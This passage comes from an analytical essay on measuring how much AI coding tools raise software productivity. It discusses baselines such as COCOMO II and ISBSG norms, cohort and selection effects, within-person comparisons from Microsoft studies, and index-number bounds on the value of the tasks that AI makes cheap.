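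The mix of programming languages also changed. JavaScript or TypeScript was the main language in 42 to 58 per cent of projects in 2021–2023 and in 71 to 74 per cent in 2024–2025. To check whether this explained the growth in project size, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the 157 projects in those two languages. Later cohorts still had larger projects, with a rank correlation between year and size of 0.42, against 0.45 for all projects. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every later project was larger than every earlier one.) So the change in language can't be the main cause. Heavier JavaScript templates could still be a cause, because the check doesn't exclude them.

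A trend this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The test needs no base year because it uses all five cohorts at once. But it shows only that later projects tend to be larger, which could be due to AI or to any of the changes on the researchers' list.

Code size stayed level in 2023 and doubled in 2024, which fits students taking up the tools gradually. But a new template or marking scheme in 2024 would produce the same pattern. The study covers only one course at one institution, so its ratios do not carry over to other courses, let alone to firms.

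### Industry norms

A team with no records of its own can compare itself with an industry norm. One of the best known is COCOMO II, the Constructive Cost Model, a formula that predicts how much labour a software project will need. Barry Boehm published the original model in 1981, and his group at the University of Southern California fitted the later version to 161 projects. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives it as

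PM = A × Size^E × EM₁ × … × EM₁₇, with E = B + 0.01 × (SF₁ + … + SF₅).

PM is effort in person-months of 152 working hours, and Size is thousands of lines of new code. The constants are A = 2.94 and B = 0.91. The five scale factors (SF), such as the maturity of the firm's processes, set the exponent E. The seventeen effort multipliers (EM) cover the product, the staff and the working conditions, and each equals 1 for an average project.

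For a project of 100,000 lines with average ratings throughout, the exponent E is about 1.10 and the formula gives 466 person-months. That is about 215 lines per person-month, or 11 per working day. Another example in the manual, for an "average, large project" of the same length, uses an E of 1.15 and gets 587 person-months. This small change in E lowers the standard output rate by a fifth and would raise a team's ratio by about a quarter.

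COCOMO II also has no single output rate, because its exponent makes larger projects need more labour per line. With average ratings, the rate is about 270 lines per person-month for a project of 10,000 lines and about 170 for one of a million. The analyst therefore has to work out the standard rate for a project of the same size as the one being measured.

The multipliers can change the result far more. At the 90th percentile of ability, the multiplier is 0.71 for analysts and 0.76 for programmers. Together they cut the predicted effort by 46 per cent, which nearly doubles the standard output rate. A firm that hires engineers this good but measures them against the average project would show a ratio of about 1.85 without any AI. The multiplier for software tools ranges from 1.17 for a team with little more than an editor and a debugger to 0.78 for one with mature, well-integrated tools.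 These are the tools of 2000, so whoever makes the comparison still has to rate the team's ordinary tools before estimating what AI adds.

The wide range is intentional. An earlier edition of the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* explains that the model produces ranges of cost and effort, whose width depends on how much the user knows about the project. With the 2000 constants, changing only the five scale factors from their best to their worst ratings raises the estimate for the 100,000-line project from 194 person-months to 833.

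The Center found that the model became significantly more accurate once an organisation adjusted the constant A to fit its own past projects, and it advises using at least five of them. In its invented example, adjusting A to eight projects lowers it from 2.94 to 2.62, which raises the standard output rate by 12 per cent. A firm with five well-documented projects from before it adopted AI tools could use them directly as its baseline, so the formula helps mainly when the old projects differ in size from the new ones.

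AI tools also make lines of code a less reliable unit of output. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a cost model for work by coding agents, notes that COCOMO II is still widely used, though critics have objected from the start to its reliance on lines of code. When an agent writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, COCOMO II estimates slightly more than twice the work.

A norm in function points avoids that problem. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a not-for-profit founded by national software-measurement associations in 1997, collects records of finished projects from firms. Its main measure is the project delivery rate, the hours spent per function point (ISBSG, *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects*, 2026). This is the inverse of an output rate, so lower is better. If comparable past projects took 8 hours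 per function point and a team with AI takes 3.2, the output ratio is 8 / 3.2 = 2.5.

Comparable projects are hard to find. ISBSG's *Development & Enhancement Repository Demographics* (2025) describes the 13,147 projects then in the collection. Three-quarters of them changed an existing system, and 94 per cent of those with a known type were business applications, such as accounting and customer records. Some 29 per cent ran on mainframes. Of the projects that named a method, 57 per cent used the waterfall model, in which a team completes each stage before starting the next. A start-up's project to build a phone app with coding agents has little in common with these projects.

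Filtering the collection shrinks it quickly. The projects are measured in several kinds of function point, which are different units, and only 1,032 have COSMIC points, the kind the instructor counted for the Japanese students. Many records also have gaps, with team size present for only 4,882 of the 13,147. Firms choose whether to submit, and those that count function points and volunteer their results may be better organised than most, which would raise the norm and lower the ratio.

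A growing share of new submissions to industry collections such as ISBSG, which had 13,718 projects by August 2026, will come from teams that use AI. An analyst therefore needs to restrict the norm to projects that finished before the tools spread. ISBSG itself separated projects this way for a short report comparing those from before and after AI.

Some studies calculate a norm from several others and then treat it as a measurement. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) tests an AI system that reads old business software and writes down the rules it contains. It estimates the time for manual work from a reading speed of 100 lines an hour, multiplies that time by 1.8 to allow for a team with four roles, and adds 18 and 13 per cent for analysis and design, based on ISBSG figures. A program of 10,000 lines comes to 180 hours before the additions and about 236 after them, but nobody did the manual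 work. The reported time saving of 99.4 per cent is equivalent to a ratio of manual to AI time of about 167. If people could read twice as fast, the saving would still be 98.8 per cent, but the ratio would be 83. A saving that close to 100 per cent changes little when the baseline is wrong, so it looks much more reliable than the ratio.

### How long a skilled person would take

Instead of using past output, the analyst can also ask how many hours a skilled person would need to do the same work without AI. The output ratio is then those hours divided by the hours people actually spent. Because both figures cover the same work, its size and difficulty cancel out. However, the figure for hours without AI is usually someone's estimate.

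In *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026), six students used AI tools over one academic term to build an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The team logged 35.2 hours. Looking back over the recorded tasks, they estimated that professionals without AI would have needed 329 hours, 9.3 times as many.

The researchers compared costs as well as hours, and first reported that the work would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. They then found two mistakes. They had priced the AI by the amount of text it processed, although the team paid a flat monthly subscription. They had also used professional wages from national surveys, which were about 85 per cent higher than pay in the region where the students worked. Correcting both mistakes reduced the ratio to 9.9. That figure assumes a senior developer who already knows the technology, and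 Neves and colleagues think the ratio would be between 13 and 16 for a mid-level developer.

The hours are as doubtful as the prices. The six students logged 35.2 hours in total over the term, less than six hours each, yet they delivered about 21,000 lines of code, 201 automated tests and more than 25 features. If they logged only half of their time, the ratio of hours falls from 9.3 to 4.7.

For the same project of 21,000 lines, COCOMO II with average ratings estimates about 84 person-months, or some 12,700 hours, which is 39 times the students' estimate. Rating the hypothetical professionals at the 90th percentile for both analysis and programming still gives about 6,900 hours. Part of the gap arises because COCOMO II includes management, documentation and testing up to the customer's acceptance, and counts logical statements where the students' tool counted physical lines. AI-written code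 may also be wordier than a professional's, and the students may have guessed too low. The project's output ratio is 9 with the students' estimate as the standard and 360 with COCOMO II at average ratings.

Measuring how long a skilled person takes is better than guessing, but it requires skilled people who are willing to do the work by hand. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. A trial that loses such tasks can't measure the largest time savings.

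Anthropic avoids some of these problems with a fixed test that it gives to every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. It can rewrite the code, time it and try again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic reports that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

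This is a standard rate in the proper sense, a fixed amount of output for a known amount of skilled labour on a task that stays the same from year to year. Differences in cohort, task mix and team size therefore don't affect the comparison. Dividing 52 by 4 gives 13, but this doesn't mean Claude Mythos Preview is 13 times as productive as the researcher, because the figures measure only how fast the code runs. Without the model's time, or the time of the person supervising it, the test yields no output ratio.

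Converting a 52-fold speedup into human hours also requires assuming how long a person would take to make the code four times as fast. Speedups multiply, so two fourfold rounds make the code 16 times as fast and three make it 64 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup therefore equals about 2.9 rounds. If every round took a person four to eight hours, the total would be 11 to 23 hours. But the easiest savings come first, so later rounds would probably take much longer, if a person could manage them at all.

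Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a gain in real training speed. Any competent programmer could achieve a large multiple on badly written starting code. The company considers it informative to compare successive models, or a model and a person, on the same code. Both comparisons are sound for this narrow task with a clear score, but most engineering work has no such score.

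For ordinary work, Anthropic also falls back on estimates. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge judged that a person would have needed four years to do the same. At 152 hours a month, that is about 9 hours per fix, which is believable. But the company gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. Four years is therefore a fair estimate of the effort involved, but Anthropic did not save four years of salary, because it would not have paid anyone to do the work.

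### Fixing the base in advance

An analyst who picks the base after seeing the results can get almost any ratio the data allow, and may do so without meaning to. Dropping 2021 from the student data because it was small and disrupted is reasonable, but it also lowers the ratio, and a reader can't tell whether the analyst would have dropped an equally poor year if doing so had raised the ratio.

The analyst should choose the base period before looking at present output, and write down the choice and the reasons for it. The analyst should also decide and record at this stage whether to use means or medians, what to exclude from the count, and how to treat people in the base period who already had an early AI tool. A firm that uses COCOMO II should rate its staff and its ordinary tools then too, because those ratings can double the result.

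Often the old figures have been on a dashboard for years, so it is too late to choose a base without knowing which year was weak. It then matters more to show the ratio for every reasonable base. A base is reasonable if it mostly predates the tools, uses the same counting rules as the present figure, and has enough people or projects that one odd case does not decide the result. A base with a known defect can be included if the defect is noted beside it. For example, final code size in the 2025 student projects was 3.0 times that of 2022, 4.8 times that of 2021 (19 projects, partly remote), and 3.2 times the median for 2021–2023, a period that includes one cohort with access to ChatGPT.

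## When the people differ

Even with a well-chosen base year, the analyst is comparing different people. Nobody can measure the cohort factor directly, but analysts can find out how each group was formed and sometimes compare the same people at different times.

### How cohorts come to differ

The most obvious cause of differences between cohorts is a change in entry standards. A university that raises its admission requirements gets a stronger intake, and so does a firm with more applicants per job. Hiring also changes the mix of experience. Suppose beginners produce 6 units a month and experienced engineers 12, and a firm stops recruiting graduates until beginners fall from half its engineers to a quarter. Average output rises from 9 units to 10.5, a ratio of 1.17, though nobody works any faster.

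Departures matter as much as arrivals, and AI tools can affect who leaves. In an invented course of 100 students, 20 used to drop out and the other 80 averaged 12 function points. With AI tools those 80 would average 15, a ratio of 1.25, but ten students who would have dropped out now finish as well, with 6 points each. The average for finishers is then 14, and the ratio falls to 1.17 because the tools kept more students in the course. Dividing the total points by everyone who enrolled, with dropouts counted as zero, avoids this problem. The average rises from 9.6 points to 12.6, a ratio of 1.31 that includes the benefit of the extra finishers.

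The hardest difference to deal with arises because people choose whether to use the tools. Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, studied the technology division of a large Norwegian public-sector organisation, where about 100 developers volunteered for Copilot licences in September 2023. They followed the commits of 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users from a year before that date to a year after.

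| Group | Lines added per week, year before | Lines added per week, year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Copilot users | 188 | 200 | 1.06 |
| 14 non-users | 80 | about 70 | about 0.9 |

In the second year the users added nearly three times as many lines as the non-users, but they had already added more than twice as many before Copilot arrived. The rise among the users was too small to be statistically significant. Comparing only AI users in the present with all developers in the past would be misleading here. All 39 developers averaged about 149 lines in the first year, so the users' 200 lines in the second year would give a ratio of 1.34, but most of that apparent increase comes from leaving out the less active colleagues.

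The same selection appears in a much larger group. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of agents that programmers run from a text terminal. Engineers who had opened two or more pull requests a week beforehand had 34 per cent higher odds of trying Copilot's agent than engineers who had opened none. Among those who tried it, the busiest group also had 31 per cent higher odds of continuing to use it.

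The group of users also changes as a tool spreads. An earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found a gain in open-source projects that faded within a few months, while Murphy-Hill and colleagues saw no clear fading over four months. They offer two possible explanations. The agents of 2026 may be better, or the Cursor study's averages over whole projects may have fallen as use spread from keen early adopters to people who got less out of the tool. A firm that reports the output of its "AI users" every month has the same problem, because the group changes from month to month.

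### A weak or strong year as the base

Cohorts also differ by chance, and a chance difference in the baseline cohort distorts the measured gain. Suppose a course's students usually produce 10 units each and AI tools raise output by 20 per cent, so an ordinary cohort produces 12 with the tools. Compared with a weak earlier cohort that produced 8, the tools appear to raise output by 50 per cent. Compared with a strong one that produced 12, they appear to have no effect.

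This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods paper in epidemiology, notes that the effect grows with measurement error and when researchers follow up only people whom they selected by their starting value. A new cohort owes nothing to the last one's luck, so its expected output is simply the long-run average. When the analyst measures the same team twice, part of a low score is lasting, and the expected second score is

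M + r × (X − M),

where X is the first score, M is the average of all teams, and r is the share of the variation between teams that lasts from one measurement to the next. If the average is 10, a team scores 6 and r is 0.5, the team should reach 8 next time with no help at all. That is a rise of a third, and a manager who gave the weakest teams AI tools first would credit the tools with it.

Chile made a version of this mistake with schools. Its P-900 programme gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below certain cutoffs, so some schools qualified because of one bad year. In *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions*, Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003) found that conventional methods greatly overstated the programme's effect. They got a fairer estimate by comparing schools just on either side of the cutoff, whose luck should have been similar. The programme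 still had a significant effect, but a much smaller one than people believed.

Firms and teachers who choose a bad baseline usually do so by accident, because a bad year often prompts them to buy new tools and the last year before the tools is the most natural baseline. This problem is most likely to affect small cohorts, such as the 2021 teams in the study by Shakil and colleagues.

### More than one earlier cohort

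Comparing several earlier cohorts shows how much output varies in ordinary years. If the cohorts differ only by luck, each is equally likely to be the best, so the newest beats all n earlier cohorts with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is one half with one earlier cohort and one third with two.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compared an introductory programming course that permitted AI with two earlier cohorts. The researchers argue that a strong intake probably does not explain their results, because the two earlier cohorts had similar results. The similarity is some evidence for this, but two cohorts can be similar by chance. If cohort averages are normally distributed, two of them will fall within half a standard deviation of each other more than a quarter of the time.

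A much longer record comes from a computer networks course at a university in Iași, Romania. Branisteanu, Alboaie and Panu (2025), in *Capturing the changing landscape of student code*, analysed over 4,300 individual projects from thirteen academic years, 2012 to 2025. Ten of those years ended before ChatGPT appeared. If the years were ranked at random, the two full academic years that began after its release would both outrank all ten earlier years about one time in 66.

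The researchers found a sudden change after the release of GPT-based tools. Students produced much more code, and its structure was simpler, which surprised the researchers. Average scores for skill and structure rose after 2022 but the medians stayed level, which they took to mean that some students had adopted the tools far more than others. Language models helped produce the quality scores and may favour code that looks like their own, so the growth in volume is the more reliable finding.

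A long record of earlier cohorts makes an unusual intake an unlikely explanation for a sudden jump in results. It can also reveal a slow drift in the students that would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the tools. It cannot rule out the effect of a new assignment or marking scheme introduced in the same year as ChatGPT.

### Two classes with different chatbots

Kataoka, Li and Matsuno had only one earlier cohort, but the rest of the course was unusually steady, and the content and instructors stayed the same in 2024 and 2025. The course was compulsory, so nobody could opt in because they liked AI, and each student worked alone, which rules out differences in team size.

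| Function points per student | 2024 (48 students) | 2025 (46 students) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.56 | 30.13 | 3.2 |
| Median | 8.0 | 29.5 | 3.7 |
| Standard deviation | 7.06 | 17.16 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

The median rose even more than the mean, so a few exceptional projects cannot explain the change. The gap between strong and weak students widened in absolute terms but shrank relative to the class average.

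The 2025 class may simply have been better. A rough estimate from the spread of the scores, allowing for chance differences between individual students in classes of this size, puts the ratio of the means between about 2.4 and 4.1, well above 1. This does not rule out that one intake was stronger overall. Kataoka and colleagues tested every student's programming skill on a six-level scale, but they do not report whether the two classes started at the same level.

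A difference in skill may not have mattered much, because the correlation between skill and application size was only 0.16. At that correlation, a class one standard deviation more skilled would build applications less than 3 points larger, while the actual gap was over 20 points. However, the correlation was calculated only from students who had AI tools, and the skill test did not measure motivation, ambition or experience with chatbots.

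The two classes probably differed in their experience with chatbots. Japanese universities start in April, so third-year students in 2024 who had progressed on time entered in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. The 2025 class entered in April 2023 and could have used a chatbot from their first programming lesson. This difference is a confound for a teacher who wants to know what a better model adds for a given class, but part of the effect for a teacher who wants to know the total effect of AI on students.

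Most of the 2024 class already used ChatGPT, usually with GPT-4o, so the ratio of 3.2 estimates the gain from moving from that model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger Google model that most of the 2025 class used. The full gain over working without AI would be about 4.7 times if GPT-4o had already raised the 2024 students' output by half, or about 2.8 times if checking its mistakes had cut their output by a tenth. The study cannot show which is closer, because no class in it worked without AI.

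### Finding the AI users with a detector

*Pre-Post AI Comparisons* studies one university's final-year project course. The 2018 cohort worked without AI, while the 2023 cohort had access to Copilot and ChatGPT. To separate the effect of AI from five years of change in teaching and in programmers' habits, the researchers tried to identify the 2023 teams that had relied on AI and compared only those teams with the 2018 cohort.

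Their detector, Binoculars, runs two closely related language models over each piece of code. It divides how unlikely the code is under one model by how unlikely the other model's predictions are under that same model. A low ratio suggests machine-written text. The researchers averaged the scores for each team and set the threshold just above the highest-scoring team of 2018. Two of the 22 teams from 2023 passed it.

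These two teams worked differently from the eight teams of 2018. Colleagues reviewed 54 per cent of their pull requests before merging, compared with 24 per cent in 2018, and they kept nearly every branch (a separate line of work on the code) to a single feature. They opened about 160 pull requests per team, compared with 89 in 2018, but each held about a third as many features.

Detector error undermines the comparison. If the 2023 teams had written everything by hand in the style of 2018, each would still have had a one-in-nine chance of outscoring all eight earlier teams, because any of the nine would be equally likely to score highest. About two or three of the 22 teams would then do so by luck. Three did, and one of those fell just short of the threshold. So passing the threshold is not, by itself, evidence that a team used AI.

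The scores for single files are more informative, and they also show how often the detector is wrong. It flagged 40 of the 192 files in one 2018 project, written before these assistants existed. In an early run it also flagged two 2023 teams, largely because of standard files that their programming frameworks had generated, which the researchers then filtered out. But it flagged 95 of 133 files from the highest-scoring 2023 team, a far higher rate than in the 2018 project, so that team probably did use AI heavily.

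The detector also misses teams that edited the AI's code before saving it. The researchers think about six teams made substantial use of AI, but the true number could be higher, since all 22 had access. Misclassified teams would distort a comparison of flagged and unflagged teams within 2023, which is the obvious improvement to the design. For example, if AI users review 60 per cent of their pull requests and others review 40 per cent, and if 80 per cent of flagged teams and half of unflagged teams are AI users, then flagged teams would average 56 per cent and unflagged teams 50 per cent. A true difference of 20 percentage points would therefore appear as 6.

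The study compares the flagged teams with 2018, which leaves the five-year gap in place. This comparison also adds a selection problem, because the detector picks out teams that left AI code largely unchanged. The researchers suggest that such teams may simply be more conscientious, and they conclude that their data cannot show whether AI caused the changes.

### People as their own baseline

Comparing each person only with themselves at another time cancels out lasting differences between people. Suppose Ana merges 2 pull requests in a week without AI and 3 with it, and Ben merges 6 without and 9 with it. AI raises each person's output by half, but Ana uses it in one week out of four and Ben in three. Pooling the eight weeks gives an average of 7.5 for AI weeks and 3 for the others. That ratio of 2.5 overstates the gain because most of the AI weeks are Ben's. Comparing each person with themselves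 gives the correct ratio of 1.5.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did this for 16,223 Microsoft software engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. Their statistical model is

log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + a × coding hours + b × browser hours + level of Copilot use.

The engineer term, which statisticians call a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each person. It accounts for whatever stays the same about them over the period, such as their skill and role. The week term does the same for events that affected everyone, such as holidays. The hours, which come from records of activity on the engineers' computers, are included because people who code for longer will both use Copilot more and finish more work.

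At equal hours, engineers completed 21 per cent more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39 per cent more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5 per cent more in weeks of heavy use. The model associates about 16 extra hours of coding with the same increase as heavy use. Averaged over all weeks, including the one-third of weeks when engineers did not use Copilot, the gain is about 23 per cent.

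Holding hours constant means that the study measures output per hour. If Copilot let engineers finish the same work in fewer hours, the model would leave that saving out, and the total gain would be larger. The researchers then ran seven checks on other explanations:

| Other explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers use every kind of AI more in lively weeks | Use of Copilot in Word, Teams and other office programs | About 3 per cent more pull requests at most |
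| The whole team had a busy week | Pull requests by the engineer's teammates | 1 to 2 per cent more |
| Time moved from reviewing to writing | Reviews of other people's code | These rose too |
| Productive spells last several weeks | Copilot use in the week before and the week after | No positive link |
| Engineers cut work into smaller pieces | Pull requests touching seven or more files | 70 per cent more with heavy use |
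| Engineers did easier work | Leaving out pull requests with only settings or documentation | 58 per cent more with heavy use |
| The result depends on how one measures use | Days of use instead of number of interactions | 54 per cent more with heavy use |

These results make a busy team or a general burst of enthusiasm for AI unlikely explanations, but they do less to rule out differences in the kind of work. An engineer who spends a week hunting an obscure bug may spend the usual hours in the code editor but type little and finish nothing. Copilot also offers suggestions as people type, and the researchers counted those suggestions as use, so writing new code in itself raises measured Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues name easier tasks and bursts of motivation as the remaining threats.

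The later study of Microsoft's terminal agents also compared engineers with themselves. Engineers merged 15 per cent more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50 per cent more in weeks with five or more. The model did not account for hours worked, so someone who took two days off would have fewer days of use and fewer pull requests, which probably inflates the higher figure. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a gain of 24 per cent when they instead compared early adopters with a forecast built from engineers who never used the agents.

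### Pairing across eras

Both Microsoft studies compare weeks within a period when some AI was already available. Comparing the same people before and after the tools arrived is harder, and it can overturn a result. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), a preprint from September, includes such a comparison at an enterprise software company. The paper groups commits into sessions, with no more than four hours between one commit and the next, and calculates a survivor ratio for each session, which is the net lines added divided by all lines added or deleted. A session that adds 80 lines and deletes 20 scores 0.6. The ratio measures how much of the editing ended as growth in the code, not productivity.

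Sessions by human programmers in 2021–2022 averaged 0.39, and AI-assisted sessions in 2025–2026 averaged about 0.55. The gap of 0.16 was far too large to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for developer and code repository. But only 12 people had usable sessions in both periods. Nine of the 12 scored higher in the AI era, with a median rise of 0.117. Only four of the 12 had at least 50 commits in each period, which made their averages more reliable. Two of those four scored higher and two lower, and the median change was a rise of 0.017.

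Four people are too few to show that the true change is zero, and the person with the most data had an increase of 0.32. The pairing does show that the gap between groups is poor evidence of a change within individuals, since the gap shrinks when the data on each person improve. The gap may come largely from different people working on different repositories.

Pairing programmers across the two periods also took a lot of work, because the same person can appear in a repository's log under a work address, a private address and a contractor account. Automatic matching treated some individuals as two people, so a reviewer went through 155 recorded identities by hand and reduced them to 62 people. The records also differed between periods, with every commit included from the early period but only those that credited Claude from the later one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore warn against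 comparing volumes of output, since one developer's earlier commits outnumbered the later ones by about 33 to 1.

### What pairing cannot remove

The same person's output can change with experience. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded engineers with under six months at the company from their comparison by length of service, because new hires merge more each month as they settle in, with or without AI. Engineers in their first year still showed an unusually large gain, which the researchers suspect is partly due to the same settling-in. The effect compounds over longer periods, so someone who improves by 5 per cent a year without AI tools will produce 16 per cent more after three years.

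Pairing also limits the comparison to people who stayed. They have more experience with the code than the average colleague, and they may differ in other ways from those who left. An analyst who follows a fixed group should report how many original members remain and compare the early output of those who stayed and those who left.

An engineer facing a deadline may use every tool available and also work harder in each hour, so weeks of unusual effort can still bias the comparison. Including a constant for each engineer does not correct for this because effort changes from week to week, and counting hours does not measure how hard someone worked.

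Comparing engineers with themselves still leaves differences between periods, which are the largest remaining confounder. Heilman and colleagues could separate Copilot's effect from other changes over time because in any given week some engineers used it heavily and others not at all. If a firm gives every engineer an agent on the same day, there is no such variation, and comparing engineers with themselves cannot separate the agent's effect from that of anything else that began at the same time.

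## When the tasks change

An engineer who stays at one firm for five years may end up doing quite different work. Some of this change has nothing to do with AI, such as when engineers move from building features to finding bugs after a product launch. But AI tools also change the mix of work, because they speed up some tasks far more than others and people then do more of the tasks that sped up most.

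Working hours are limited, so people choose tasks partly by how long they take. In 2021, an engineer might have decided that a small program to tidy up log files was not worth an afternoon. If an agent can write it in six minutes, the same engineer will probably ask for it, and for several others like it. Some developers in METR's late-2025 experiment reported that they now attempted different types of task that suited the agents. The mix of tasks in a working week therefore changes, and the measured gain depends on whether the analyst uses the old mix or the new one.

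### One week measured three ways

Suppose a person works 40 hours a week, both before and after getting AI tools. They split that time between core tasks, which the firm hired them to do, and building small tools that are handy to have, such as scripts and charts.

| | Core tasks | Small tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per task before AI | 1 | 2 |
| Hours per task with AI | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tasks per week before AI | 30 | 5 |
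| Tasks per week with AI | 30 | 160 |

Both weeks add up to 40 hours, but the gain could be any of these:

| Measure | Calculation | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 190 / 35 | 5.4 | How many times as many items does the person finish? |
| Old basket | 40 / (30 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1) = 40 / 24.5 | 1.6 | How many times as fast could the person now do the old week's work? |
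| New basket | (30 × 1 + 160 × 2) / 40 = 350 / 40 | 8.75 | How many times as long would the new week's work have taken without AI? |

The task count is the least useful of the three because it gives a six-minute tool the same weight as a 48-minute core task. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who writes ten pull requests in a day with Claude, of which nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change.

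Economists have long had the same difficulty measuring inflation, since people buy more of what has become cheap. A Laspeyres price index tracks the cost of the basket people bought in the earlier period, and a Paasche price index tracks the cost of the basket they buy now. With hours in place of prices and tasks in place of goods, the old mix of tasks takes 0.61 times as many hours as it did before (Laspeyres), and the new mix takes 0.11 times as many (Paasche). The gains of 1.6 and 8.75 are the reciprocals of these ratios.

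An analyst trying to hold the task mix constant can get the new-basket figure by mistake if they weight the growth in each kind of task by its share of the old working week. Core tasks took 75 per cent of the time and did not grow, while tools took 25 per cent and grew 32-fold, so the result is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 32 = 8.75. This is the new-basket figure because the calculation counts each of the 160 tools as two hours of work, the time it would once have taken.

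Other ratios in this field are also new-basket figures. Neves and colleagues estimated that professionals would have needed 9.3 times as many hours as their six students, based on the software the students built with AI rather than what they would have built without it. The AI effect, N / C, is also a new-basket figure because C refers to people's present work. It soundly measures speed on that work, but people would have done different work without the tools.

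### Why speed on new tasks overstates value

What a firm usually wants to know is the uplift, the factor by which a person's useful output rises because of AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, approached this through the theory of consumer demand. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, treated the time that AI saves as a fall in prices. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, then worked out the consequences for people who divide their time among tasks, and METR (2026) summarised them in one line:

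uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The economist Konüs derived this inequality for the cost of living in 1924. The invented week shows why it holds. With AI, the person could have kept the old proportions and done 1.6 times as much of everything, about 49 core tasks and 8 tools. They chose 30 core tasks and 160 tools instead, so the new week must be worth at least 1.6 times as much to them as the old one. Before AI, 40 hours at the new proportions would have covered only about 3.4 core tasks and 18 tools, 1/8.75 of the new week. They chose 30 core tasks and 5 tools instead, so the old week was worth at least 1/8.75 of the new one. The new week is therefore worth between 1.6 and 8.75 times as much as the old one. These bounds hold if the person spends time where it is most valuable and doubling every task doubles the value.

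The answer's position within the range depends on how well one kind of task can replace another. A common economic formula, set so that each week was the person's best choice at the time, gives (0.75 + 0.25 × 32^0.2)^5, or about 3.1. The exponent of 0.2 follows from how strongly the person shifted towards tools once they took less time. A report that used the new basket could therefore show an 8.75-fold gain when value had only about tripled.

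The range widens as the time needed for one task falls further. In METR's example, documents and pull requests matter equally and AI speeds up only the pull requests. If a pull request goes from one hour to half an hour, the gain is 33 per cent on the old basket of tasks and 50 per cent on the new. If it goes from five hours to one, the gains are 67 and 200 per cent, and the gain in value is 124 per cent.

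Cunningham uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick. At METR, according to Kwa, these have included diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check. Each might have taken days by hand, so nobody would have done it without AI. In the invented week, the person stops at 160 tools, so the last one is worth about the six minutes it took, an eighth of a core task. The new basket counts it as two core tasks, about sixteen times its value.

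Kwa points out that the same reasoning gives a minimum value for such work. AI speeds up most METR staff less than 25-fold on it. Someone who spends an hour on a job that used to take 25, instead of on core work, must think the job is worth at least an hour of core work. Its value is then at least a twenty-fifth of an estimate based on the hours it used to take.

But people do not always spend their time well. If the 155 extra tools turned out to be useless, the week would be worth no more than before, because the person would still complete only 30 core tasks. The true gain would then be below the supposed minimum of 1.6. METR acknowledges that the order can reverse in practice. People act on the speedup they believe they get, which may be wrong, and they may be experimenting with a tool in the hope of a later gain. Kwa adds that writing code with AI can be more fun.

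Mixing the old and new baskets can also bias an estimate. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude would raise output across the economy by roughly 17 per cent. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 per cent of the work, weighted by wages, in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does. They also estimated that Claude cut the time for a task by 80 per cent, which is a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by ln 5 gives a little over 0.17. The 11 per cent share comes from the old basket, which should make the estimate too low. But the fivefold speedup comes from the requests that people chose to send to Claude. A paragraph that someone pastes in for translation may well go five times as fast, while the rest of a translator's work does not. METR therefore thinks 17 per cent is probably too high.

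### Asking people about value

METR tried to measure the gap between speed and value directly. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers, and it published the results in May. To measure speed, it asked how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

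| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, about March 2026 | 3 times |
| Value, about March 2026 (three wordings) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Value in March 2025, looking back | 1.3 times |
| Value in March 2027, forecast | 2.5 times |

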